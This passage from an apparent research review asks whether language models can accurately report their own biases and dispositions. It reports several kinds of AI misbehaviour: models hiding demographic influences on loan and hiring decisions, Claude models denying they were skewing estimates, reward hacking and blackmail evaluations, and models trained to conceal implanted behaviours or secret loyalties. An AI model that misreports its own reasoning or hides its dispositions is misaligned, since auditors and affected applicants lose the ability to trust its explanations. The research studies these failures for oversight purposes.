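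|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish skills (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2) |
| Admissions | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

Gender and race biases appeared in all three tasks, always in the same direction. Gao and colleagues likewise found that newer models showed either no clear racial gap in hiring or one favoring Black-coded names. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they did not test this.

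The biases about language and tone were new. QwQ-32B favored Spanish-speaking candidates for a job that did not require Spanish. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally, even though the finances were identical.

In the loan task, one sentence about religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate by 3.7 percentage points in favor of minority religions. Claude cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

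Another case involved a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income suspiciously high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have no reason to suspect that ethnicity affected the decision.

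### Small effects and a generous threshold

The 52 biases in the results, which include several versions of the same bias, had effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. These effects are small partly because the method excludes factors that models cite, and models tend to cite factors with large effects. For example, living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points in one test, but the model discussed location every time its decision flipped. In a follow-up hiring test, good English had an effect of 21.5 points, and the model cited it 79% of the time. In loan decisions, good English had a much smaller effect and models rarely cited it.

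For Claude's loan decisions, the researchers started with 152 factors. They excluded 127 because Claude cited them too often and another 22 because they had no significant effect, which left three. The researchers excluded 68 of the 127 before testing whether they had any effect, so the 127 can't all be counted as biases that Claude disclosed.

The researchers also counted a factor as cited when the model mentioned it only to dismiss it. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. If the background did affect the decision, that statement was false, but the method would still treat the factor as verbalized.

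The 30% threshold can also make a model look less candid than it is. In the worked example, 70 flips went against the overall trend. If these were due to chance, about 70 of the 120 flips in the other direction probably were too. That leaves about 50 flips, or 26% of all 190, attributable to religion. A model that cited religion in only those 50 cases would fall below the threshold despite being perfectly candid.

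For Claude's religion bias, the published p-value implies that roughly 355 pairs flipped, with about 92 more flips in one direction than in the other, which is also 26% of the flips. Claude's 12.4% is therefore about half of what this standard requires. Under a stricter standard, Claude would have to mention religion whenever religion made approval more likely, even if the decision stayed the same.

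### Earlier evidence from hiring and stereotypes

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger effects in hiring. In a simple test with instructions not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The models favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11.

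The researchers then searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender as a factor and found none. They looked most closely at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Its reasoning never mentioned the signal, although the interview rates differed by 10 to 11 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of these changes. Claude had been instructed not to discriminate, so citing race would have meant admitting that it had broken its instructions.

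*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang et al., 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) studied models that pass obvious tests of bias. When a question about social groups lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. But when the researchers asked it to write "black" or "white" next to each word in a list, it put "white" next to all eight positive words and "black" next to all eight negative ones.

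To score bias, they add the share of each group's words that fit the stereotype and subtract 1. The score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one test, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about .43. Across eight models, the researchers found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* also found biased associations in medical settings, with average scores of .45 for GPT-4o and .22 for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

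These associations also predicted decisions. When GPT-4 had to assign a Black and a White candidate to two jobs, it was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for secretary and the White candidate for executive. The later hiring studies found bias in the opposite direction, but they tested newer models, which judged each candidate separately instead of dividing two roles between two people. "I favor minority candidates" could therefore be true of a model in one task and false in another, so a useful self-report has to specify the task.

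Bai and colleagues also don't compare self-report with behavior, because answering "not enough information" is itself behavior, on a test whose purpose is easy to recognize. We can't infer from that answer whether GPT-4 would have predicted its own word associations.

### Leaving a bias out, denying it and not knowing about it

In the hiring and loan studies, models explained their decisions but left out a factor that influenced those decisions. Such omissions are a problem for anyone who monitors models by reading their reasoning. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models and found that the correlation between bias in their reasoning and bias in their answers was below .6 in most cases. But an omission does not show what a model would say if asked about the factor.

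Newer models also fail to report some biases. Betley and colleagues had users ask for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful in 50% of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was considering leaving Anthropic. Unlike the other models, Fable often mentioned a possible conflict of interest, at least when the offer was from Anthropic. That warns the user but does not reveal that the choice of papers changed depending on which job was at Anthropic.

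Denial is a different failure, because the model makes a false statement about the influence. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, a user asks for an accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that money will go to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the other way around. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when no money is at stake, so an unbiased model's estimate should send the money to the good cause about half the time. The estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time.

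Gemini often admitted that it was aiming for the good cause, while Claude models tended to insist that they were ignoring the bet. In one run, the good cause would receive the money if the estimate was no higher than 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its estimate to 48, then 41 and finally 36 million, repeatedly calling its estimates honest.

No single run proves that a denial is false, since an honest estimate can also land on the good side. The researchers therefore calculated how many runs the bet must have influenced:

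(0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 80%

Suppose 90 of 100 runs land on the good side, and the model denies any influence in 60 of those 90. Even if the other 30 were all among the 80 biased runs, at least 50 biased runs contained a false denial. Betley and colleagues conclude that a model that keeps adjusting its estimate this way either doesn't notice what it is doing or is being dishonest about it.

These denials appeared in the model's reasoning, without anyone asking about bias. Few studies measure a bias in a model's decisions and then ask the same model directly whether it has that bias. Neither Arcuschin and colleagues nor Karvonen and Marks report doing so. The closest evidence comes from studies with somewhat different aims:

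- *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) measures a model's implicit bias and then asks it to rate its own attitudes toward the same groups. This compares associations with professed attitudes, so it does not test whether the model knows what affects its decisions.
- Kocielnik and colleagues asked models about their intention to avoid bias, and found that stronger intentions went with more stereotyped answers.
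- In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT takes Bai and colleagues' word test and then gets a prompt to question its answers. It immediately points out the bias, but its answers are still in view, so any reader could do the same.
- Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly about several measured tendencies, and the models almost always denied sycophancy.

Blandfort and Pawar also used a list experiment to test whether models were hiding what they knew. In this survey method, respondents say only how many statements on a list are true, so they never have to admit to any particular one. The method revealed nothing more where direct questions had failed. That result is more likely if the models lacked the knowledge than if they were reluctant to share it, although a model might be unable to use the list as people do.

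A model may be unable to know about its bias. To report that race swayed a decision, it would need some idea of what it would have decided without knowing the person's race. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* with 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. They compared GPT-4.1's and Qwen2.5-7B's answers with and without race and gender in the prompt. They then included race and gender again and asked each model to estimate what it would have decided without them.

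The models' estimates matched their answers without the information less closely than their ordinary answers did. The researchers measured answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" to "no". GPT-4.1's ordinary answers differed from its answers without the information by 3.85 on average, and its estimates differed by 9.24. For Qwen, the differences were 1.34 and 5.46. Gaps between some groups shrank in the estimates, but the models were much more likely to say yes, especially where they would have said no without the information. They may have overcorrected to seem fair, so the result does not prove that they could never estimate accurately.

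The researchers also let the models send a question, with information such as race or gender removed, to a fresh copy of themselves. The copy's answer shows the model what it would have decided without that information, so if the model then overrides the answer in a biased direction, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. Both models usually accepted the copy's answer, but they sometimes overrode it in the user's favor when the removed information was the user's opinion.

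Karvonen and Marks found directions in the models' activations that corresponded to race and gender. Moving each candidate's activations to a neutral point along these directions reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points, so the models represented a candidate's race and their decisions depended on it. But to report this bias, a model must also represent how much race changes its decisions, and it can represent race without doing so.

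### Why bias is a hard test for transfer

Post-training rewards models for sounding fair, so a model can answer "I treat all applicants equally" without using any information about its decisions. It did not favor any particular answer to the questions Plunkett and colleagues asked their models, such as how much Macbeth cares about ceilings. Introspection training on bias would have to overcome the rewarded answer, which is harder than teaching a model to use a scale from −100 to +100.

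Common sense is also less helpful for guessing these biases than it was for guessing Jean Valjean's cereal. Someone who suspected a model of racial bias in hiring would probably guess that it disadvantaged Black candidates, but the recent studies found the opposite. If a model correctly reported the direction and size of several such biases, its reports would be hard to dismiss as repeating what people expect, unless its training data included these studies.

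The model also can't learn about the bias by examining one decision. In the worked example, the decision stayed the same in 2,310 of 2,500 pairs, and many of the flips were probably due to chance. Even with all 2,500 pairs, the estimated effect of 2 points has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. Betley and colleagues think reinforcement learning may struggle to remove such biases because a single response does not show whether the model was biased. Training a model to report a bias is difficult for a similar reason, since researchers need thousands of decisions to establish one correct answer.

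There is some evidence that openness about artificial influences does not carry over to native ones. James Chua and Owain Evans planted hints in prompts, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and found that models trained to reason acknowledged the hints' influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same advantage on native biases by comparing QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same base model but lacks that training. Each had three unverbalized biases in the loan task, and each openly cited about 97% of the factors that had a significant effect. The comparison covered only one pair of models on one task, but a difference between artificial and native influences would make sense, because a model can point to a hint in the prompt, while a preference for formal writing is not stated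 there.

Researchers could test a model's self-reports directly against the pipeline's results. They could ask the model, before and after introspection training on unrelated instilled preferences, how many percentage points each factor adds to its approval rate. The questions should also cover factors that the model openly cites and factors with no effect, and the score should depend on whether the model gets the direction and order of the effects right. A small average error would prove very little, because a model that always answered "zero" would be off by at most 6 points on the unverbalized biases.

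## Do the answers describe the model itself or AI assistants in general?

Suppose a model reports that it often gives in when users object, and tests confirm it. The model may have some access to its own tendencies, or its answer may be based on the common complaint, found in its training data, that AI assistants flatter their users. A typical assistant would give the same correct answer either way. An answer based on descriptions of AI assistants in general would be wrong only for an unusual model, and auditors most need to find unusual models.

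Philosophers call the special way people know their own mental states "privileged access". *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can feel but other people have to infer. It also describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to write a sentence and then estimate its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The model usually reported a high temperature when they asked for a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting, and a low one when they asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence estimated the temperature just as well, so having written the sentence gave the first model no advantage.

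### How a model can read about itself

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, from news stories to science fiction. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI. For one model, they removed this text, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they added millions of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The additions made up about 1% of the training text.

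The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. This is how often each model chose the harmful ("misaligned") action:

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios that the added text covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
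| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Some of the effect remained after post-training. With a system prompt that encouraged good behavior, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

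However, a multiple-choice question about what an AI assistant would do is close to a self-report. Tice and colleagues describe their test as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. It is less clear that text about AI changes what models do in realistic settings. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar experiment that also tested models in chats and as agents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects in OpenAI's experiment tended to disappear after the models were trained to reason, and that the more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

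Developers also write documents about their own models, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's "Model Spec". *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends Claude to have, and explains that the document plays a crucial role in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training. A model that can recite such a document can also use it to answer questions about its character.

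*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) shows how to train a constitution into a model. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents describing the rules. Next, they collected answers written with the constitution in view, kept those that followed it, and trained the model on them without showing it the constitution. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with another model judging whether each answer obeyed the rules. So the model learned both a description of the intended behavior and the behavior itself.

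The description can even help produce the behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about different specifications. One specification attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to a love of affordable things, and the other attributed it to a love of American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar approach with Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. If a model trained this way correctly reported that it values affordability, the documents could have caused both the preference and the report.

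System cards, developers' reports of test results for a new model, are another source. Anthropic promises to be open in them about where Claude's behavior differs from what the company intended. A model's training data normally can't include its own system card, because the developer writes it after most of the training, but it may include its predecessors' cards. This kind of text will be hard to filter out. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi expects the constitution and the discussion around it to spread throughout future training data.

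Post-training can also teach a model directly what to say about itself. *Open Character Training* (2025) had a model write reflections on its character, including a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and then fine-tuned the model on them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) did this much earlier in training, by adding first-person reflections based on a constitution to about 10% of the pretraining documents.

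Models may learn denials in the same way. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models which writing prompt they would choose for their own enjoyment, had them respond to it, and then surveyed them about what the activity was like. Across 4,595 conversations, models denied having preferences in 11.4% of first answers and made similar denials in 18.0% of the surveys. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% to 85%. DeTure attributes the denials to training, but tested only finished models, so the study can't isolate the effect of post-training. A model can also choose a prompt and then deny having experiences without contradicting itself. Still, the results show that a model's statements about itself can depend heavily on the question.

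### Asking about "you" and about AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models' self-reports contain any information specific to the model. They asked models to predict their own behavior, then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If the self-reports do contain such information, a model's answers about itself should predict its behavior better than its answers about agents in general.

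They tested twelve model versions from six companies. Six were small or medium-sized models, such as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-nano. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Besides the tests of sycophancy, demographic bias, airline policy and blackmail already described, the nine evaluations covered:

- **Exam accuracy:** how often the model answers correctly in each subject.
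- **Reward hacking:** how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because the exam awards more points for it.
- **Forbidden tools:** how often it uses a prohibited tool when under pressure.
- **Lying:** how often it contradicts its own beliefs when a system prompt pressures it to.
- **Handoffs:** how often the airline agent passes a customer to a human.

In the simplest version, the researchers only described a situation to the model, such as a user disputing a correct answer about law, and asked in how many out of 100 such situations it would change its answer. In another version, the model saw the exact test questions one at a time and predicted its result on each. The researchers averaged up to 20 of these predictions for each condition, such as law.

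They chose the best settings for each method on one part of the data, wrote down their main predictions, and then scored the rest of the data once. Nine of the 13 predictions held, one held partly and three failed.

These are the average correlations with the model's measured behavior. The last column uses the average of what the other models predicted about themselves:

| Evaluation | Self-report from a description | Self, with test questions | AI in general, with test questions | Other models about themselves, with test questions |
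|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | .06 | .43 | .40 | .62 |
| Sycophancy | .03 | .37 | .43 | .43 |
| Reward hacking | .02 | .29 | .38 | .53 |
| Demographic bias | −.11 | .26 | .26 | .29 |
| Forbidden tools | .00 | .06 | .43 | .28 |
| Lying | .08 | .20 | .37 | .17 |
| Airline policy | .01 | .11 | −.09 | .24 |
| Handoffs | .08 | .22 | .02 | .21 |
| Blackmail and similar | .19 | .18 | .27 | .32 |
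| **Average** | **.04** | **.24** | **.28** | **.35** |

The direct self-reports barely predicted where a model would misbehave more, partly because models often gave the same answer for every condition, usually 0%, which the researchers scored as a correlation of zero. Every model did this for forbidden tools. The answers were stable when the researchers repeated the questions, so random variation doesn't explain the result.

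Showing the models the test questions helped, but asking about AI assistants in general worked about as well as asking about the model itself. In a paired comparison, the self-predictions scored .03 lower than the general ones, with a 95% interval from .10 lower to .03 higher. Even at the favorable end of that interval, asking the model about itself added very little.

The models also had no advantage in interpreting their own records. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model its measured rates in some conditions and asked it to predict the others, its predictions correlated with the measured rates at .19. Claude Sonnet 4, an outside analyst given the same records, reached .28. In a separate comparison, models did about as well with another model's record (.25) as with their own (.24).

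### Could the general answers contain self-knowledge?

A model asked about AI agents in general might answer by predicting what it would do itself. Those answers would then also draw on self-knowledge, so equal accuracy on the two questions would not show that the model lacks self-knowledge.

There is some evidence that the answers describe the model itself. In a preliminary test on exam accuracy, Blandfort and Pawar had models predict the results of other, named models. The predictions fitted the predicting model's own results better (.28) than those of the model it was asked about (.21). Reading a test question seems to start the model answering it, which may influence the prediction whichever model the prediction is about.

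The answers from other models are a better control, since another model can't draw on the target model's internal processing. But the score of .35 in the table comes from averaging the answers of ten or eleven models. Averaging cancels out individual errors, so it is not quite fair to compare .35 with the .24 from a model's own answers.

A fairer comparison scores each model's predictions separately against every model's behavior. When models could see the test questions, their predictions correlated at .27 with their own behavior and at .25 with other models' behavior, an own-model advantage of only .02. Atkinson and colleagues cite a similar finding about judgments of language, where similarity between models largely explained an apparent advantage in self-report.

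Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether the wording of the descriptions had hidden a difference between answers about the model itself and answers about AI in general. The original descriptions addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about AI in general. The researchers rewrote the descriptions in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. With the test questions, the correlations were .37 for the model itself and .38 for AI in general. With descriptions alone, they were .07 and .06.

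The two questions scored equally but often ranked the conditions differently, so the question about the model itself could still have captured something the general one missed. To test this, the researchers subtracted each model's general answer from its answer about itself, then checked whether the difference predicted how the model's behavior differed from the other models' average. The correlations ranged from −.03 to .05, and none was clearly different from zero. This is strong evidence against useful self-knowledge in these answers, because the test isolates what changes when the question is about "you".

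Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learned a shared picture of AI assistants from text, and that ordinary training does not reward a model for tracking its own tendencies. This fits the experiments by Tice and colleagues, but Blandfort and Pawar did not vary the training text, so they can't confirm where the picture came from.

### How much is there for a model to know about itself?

A test can detect self-knowledge only if models differ in what it measures. If every model does poorly on the same exam subjects, a model can predict its own results well from general knowledge, and asking it about itself can't improve the prediction much.

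Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behavior was specific to it. Let r_pool be the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and let the ceiling be the noise ceiling, the best correlation that sampling error allows. Then:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / ceiling)²

Dividing r_pool by the ceiling corrects for noise in the measured rates. Squaring the result gives the share of the model's real variation that the other models' behavior accounts for, and subtracting that share from 1 gives the share specific to the model. For example, if r_pool is .60 and the ceiling is .80, the ratio is .75 and its square is about .56, so about 44% of the variation is specific to the model.

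We can also calculate roughly how well someone could predict a model from the shared pattern alone. This is the square root of 1 minus the model-specific share, as a fraction of the noise ceiling:

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Best score from the shared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | .04 | .98 |
| Reward hacking | .10 | .95 |
| Forbidden tools | .62 | .62 |
| Handoffs | .69 | .56 |
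| Demographic bias | .76 | .49 |
| Airline policy | .97 | .17 |

On exam accuracy, perfect self-knowledge could only raise the score from .98 to 1, so finding no own-model advantage there is almost no evidence about whether models know themselves. On airline policy, knowing only the shared pattern would lead to a low score, so self-knowledge could improve it a lot.

The airline test has other weaknesses. Each correlation is calculated from only seven conditions, and the models saw only the start of each task, so they had to forecast a long conversation with a customer. The share is also uncertain, because the average correlation with other models' behavior was .32 in the data used to choose the settings and −.09 in the final test.

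Demographic bias is probably the most informative evaluation, because models differed a lot, each correlation used 33 conditions, and the models could see everything that defined a test question. Only seven of the twelve versions had reliable enough measurements, but among these the self-question and the general question both scored .26. Self-reports without the test questions scored −.11. The self-question's lack of an advantage therefore can't be explained just by a lack of differences between models.

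Even the model-specific share of the variation is only an upper limit on what a model could report, because some of that share may come from quirks in how the model answers particular questions. No general self-description could capture those quirks.

### A small part that other models do not explain

One result was mildly positive. Blandfort and Pawar checked whether a model's self-predictions added anything to what the other models' behavior already predicted. They used a partial correlation, which measures the relation between two quantities after removing what a third explains. If s is the self-prediction, y the measured behavior and p the average behavior of the other models, it is:

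partial r = (r_sy − r_sp × r_yp) / √((1 − r_sp²)(1 − r_yp²))

Suppose that the self-predictions correlate at .40 with behavior and at .50 with the other models' average, which correlates at .60 with behavior. The partial correlation is (.40 − .30) / √(.75 × .64), or about .14, so most of the original .40 came from the shared pattern.

In the actual data, the average partial correlation was .12 (95% interval .05 to .20) for predictions made with the test questions. It came mainly from demographic bias (.15) and sycophancy (.21). For self-reports made from a description alone, the average was .04 (interval −.06 to .14).

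The correlation of .12 is probably not due to chance, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation that the other models leave unexplained. It may reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also arise if a model notices that a question is unusually tempting for any AI and the average of this particular group of models fails to capture that. An auditor could not do much with a correlation this small.

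### Models describe themselves more favorably than other AI

The one consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehavior, models working from descriptions predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). When the models could see the test questions, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves 7 points higher than AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs a fresh test, but a general habit of giving low numbers would not easily explain the pattern.

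Part of the explanation may be that a model can treat "Would you do this?" as a question about its policy and answer "never", whereas a question about 100 AI agents requires it to estimate how often something happens. In the wording experiment, 72% of the original self-reports were exactly 0, compared with 49% of the answers about AI in general.

Asking about AI in general reduces the bias but doesn't make the typical prediction more accurate. Across all nine evaluations, self-reports from descriptions were 19 points too low on average, while the general answers were only 7 points too low. But the average error, ignoring direction, was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for general answers. For reward hacking, self-reports were 2 points too low on average and general answers were 31 points too high. An auditor therefore can't correct a self-report by adding a fixed amount, such as 15 points.

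### Are larger models better at this?

More capable models might have more self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar compared larger and smaller models on exam accuracy, sycophancy, reward hacking and demographic bias. They left out the agent tests because several of the larger models almost never misbehaved in them. The larger models' self-reports scored only .02 higher.

But the 95% interval ran from −.12 to .17, so the data are compatible with either a useful improvement or a decline. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat an advantage below .05 as negligible, and the interval was too wide to show that the advantage was that small. Across all twelve versions, those with higher exam scores tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of .48), but with so few versions this could easily be chance (p ≈ .12).

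The larger models seemed somewhat better at predicting behavior when they saw the test questions and could reason, but this was equally true when they were asked about AI in general. They had apparently become better at judging what AI assistants do.

The researchers questioned these models between June and August 2026, and newer ones have appeared since, such as the GPT-5.6 models that Baines and colleagues used to write training examples. Because the interval is so wide, the results can't rule out that newer models know more about themselves.

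### How to separate recall from self-knowledge

When researchers assign dispositions at random, as Plunkett and colleagues did with Macbeth's weights, a model's accurate reports of them can't come from published text. Researchers can't do this with native dispositions, because the model already has them.

For native dispositions, researchers can instead look for behavior that contradicts the published description, such as the hiring biases that favored minority applicants. A model relying on published text should then get the direction of the bias wrong, unless its training data included the measurements.

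Tests should also include faults that AI assistants are known for but the model lacks. If the model wrongly admits to one of these, a bias toward flattering answers can't be the reason. That bias may explain why a model wrongly denies a fault, but the model may also be repeating its developer's description.

Researchers could also compare models trained with and without text about AI. Tice and colleagues have released such models, so others could measure how the models behave and ask them to predict it. If self-reports were much less accurate without the text, the models trained on it had probably relied on it. Each model's behavior would have to be measured separately, because removing the text changed behavior too. These models may also be too small to report on themselves at all, in which case the comparison could not show whether they rely on the text.

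The most direct test compares two versions of a model that share a description but behave differently. An experiment by Baines and colleagues comes close. They invented a world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, and wrote a "Charter" of fairness rules for choosing a crew without regard to cost. They then trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents about clerks who follow the Charter.

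The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 assignments in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. They trained another copy the same way, except that 164 examples (2%) favored the cheaper crew over the one the Charter required. This copy followed the Charter only 13% of the time.

The small change in the examples made the two copies behave very differently, but they gave nearly identical answers when asked about the Charter, how they would choose a crew, and whether they would put rules before profit. In a related experiment, a model sometimes quoted the Charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

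This shows that a self-description based on recall can look convincing and still be wrong. But the behavior was instilled, most results came from a single training run, and the researchers did not ask either copy to estimate how often it followed the Charter. Asking for that estimate would better test whether the second copy knew its behavior had changed.

Researchers could do something similar with native dispositions by comparing releases of a model that share a name and a published constitution, or by comparing one model with and without reasoning. They could then correlate the measured differences with the reported ones, as suggested earlier for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which would cancel out the effect of a description both versions had read. However, with 20 samples per version, the standard error of a difference between rates near 50% is about 16 percentage points, and with 200 samples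 it is still 5 points.

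## Can implanted behaviors be made realistic enough to test the transfer?

Researchers know what a model should report about a disposition they instilled, but instilled dispositions may be too unlike native ones to reveal much about them. Some researchers have therefore built intermediate dispositions, which are instilled but share features of native ones, such as being hidden, complex, or present before any training in self-report.

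The table lists six examples, roughly from the least to the most like a native disposition:

| Disposition | What it shares with native ones | What researchers know about it | What stays artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random preference weights | The model learns it without ever seeing a description | The exact target, plus the weights they measure afterward | Five numbers per character, from short, concentrated training |
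| A single quirk | The question doesn't reveal which behavior to describe | A one-sentence description, and how often the model shows it | One odd habit that stands out from everything else |
| A behavior the model has learned to deny | Training has also shaped what the model says about itself | The same as for a quirk | Researchers trained the denial of this particular behavior |
| Many behaviors serving one hidden goal | Several tendencies have a common cause | The goal and a list of the behaviors | Researchers wrote the list |
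| A behavior present before self-report training | Every copy of the model has it | The same as for a quirk | Researchers fine-tuned it in beforehand |
| An unplanned side effect of fine-tuning | Nobody had to choose it | Only what they measure | It is a recent change from a model they can still test |

Side effects of training fit the definition only loosely, because someone chose the training but not necessarily its result. The policies that Babu and colleagues put in a prompt are less like native dispositions than any of these, because the model could reread them.

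### One adapter for many fine-tuned copies

Plunkett and colleagues trained each model to report preferences that all had the same form. Shenoy and colleagues wanted models to describe any behavior in their own words, so they needed examples from many models with different behaviors. Their method has four steps:

1. They fine-tune many copies of one model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and give each copy a different behavior. To make a copy that downplays car safety problems, for example, they instruct the original model to do this, keep the answers in which it does, and fine-tune the copy on those answers.
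2. They write a first-person description of each copy's behavior and pair it with questions that don't give it away, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics.
3. They train one small set of added weights, the introspection adapter, on all the copies together. With the adapter attached, each copy should answer the questions with its own description.
4. They train the adapter further to prefer accurate descriptions over invented ones.

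The full collection had 682 copies in eight categories, though the main adapters used only six or seven of those categories. Some copies had a constant quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools whatever the topic. Others misbehaved only after a trigger, followed a simple rule such as always buying the cheapest home, or had a harmful habit hidden among harmless oddities.

In the third step, let M be the original model, Δᵢ the frozen weights that gave copy i its behavior, and A the introspection adapter. For a question x with the correct description y, training minimizes:

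loss(A) = −average of log P(y | x, M + Δᵢ + A)

P is the probability that the combined model assigns to the correct description, and the average covers all copies and questions. Each word adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 50%, and about 0.11 if the probability was 90%. Training changes only A, which is the same for every copy. An adapter that memorized one description would be wrong for all the other copies, so A has to learn to describe whatever Δᵢ changed.

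For the fourth step, the researchers set aside a tenth of the behaviors. The adapter described the copies that had these behaviors, and another model scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. The researchers paired descriptions that scored at least 7 with others that scored at least 2 points lower, and true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the better description in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. This penalizes invented behaviors, but every copy had a behavior to report, so the training included no case where the right answer was "nothing unusual".

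Adapters did much better on new behaviors from familiar categories than on behaviors from unfamiliar ones. With Qwen3-14B, an adapter trained on one category correctly described new behaviors from the training categories 20.5% of the time, and one trained on seven did so 64.4% of the time. On a separate set of more distant behaviors, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then stopped rising.

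The adapter probably brings out information that the copies already contain. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. For one quirk, the activations of a copy's inner layers revealed related words without any adapter, but the signal faded before the last layers. Single-layer adapters also worked less well when placed beyond the middle of the network. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' suggestion that a model can report only information that is available early enough for its later layers to put into words.

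### Behaviors that models have learned to deny

There is no reason for ordinary post-training to discourage a model from admitting that it mentions tidal pools, but it may well teach a model to deny that it flatters users or treats applicants unequally. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built such denials into their models. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Half of the models learned the behavior from chats that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 synthetic documents that described it.

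Many of the models then readily confessed, which the researchers considered unrealistic for a model that might hide its faults. They therefore used an automated questioner to collect confessions, had another model remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the edited answers. For half of the models, the training also penalized the original confessions. The 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training denial give 56 models.

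The models trained on documents still confessed more often than those trained on chats. The documents may have given the first group a description to recall, as published text about AI assistants does for native dispositions. The chat-trained models are therefore the better test of self-knowledge.

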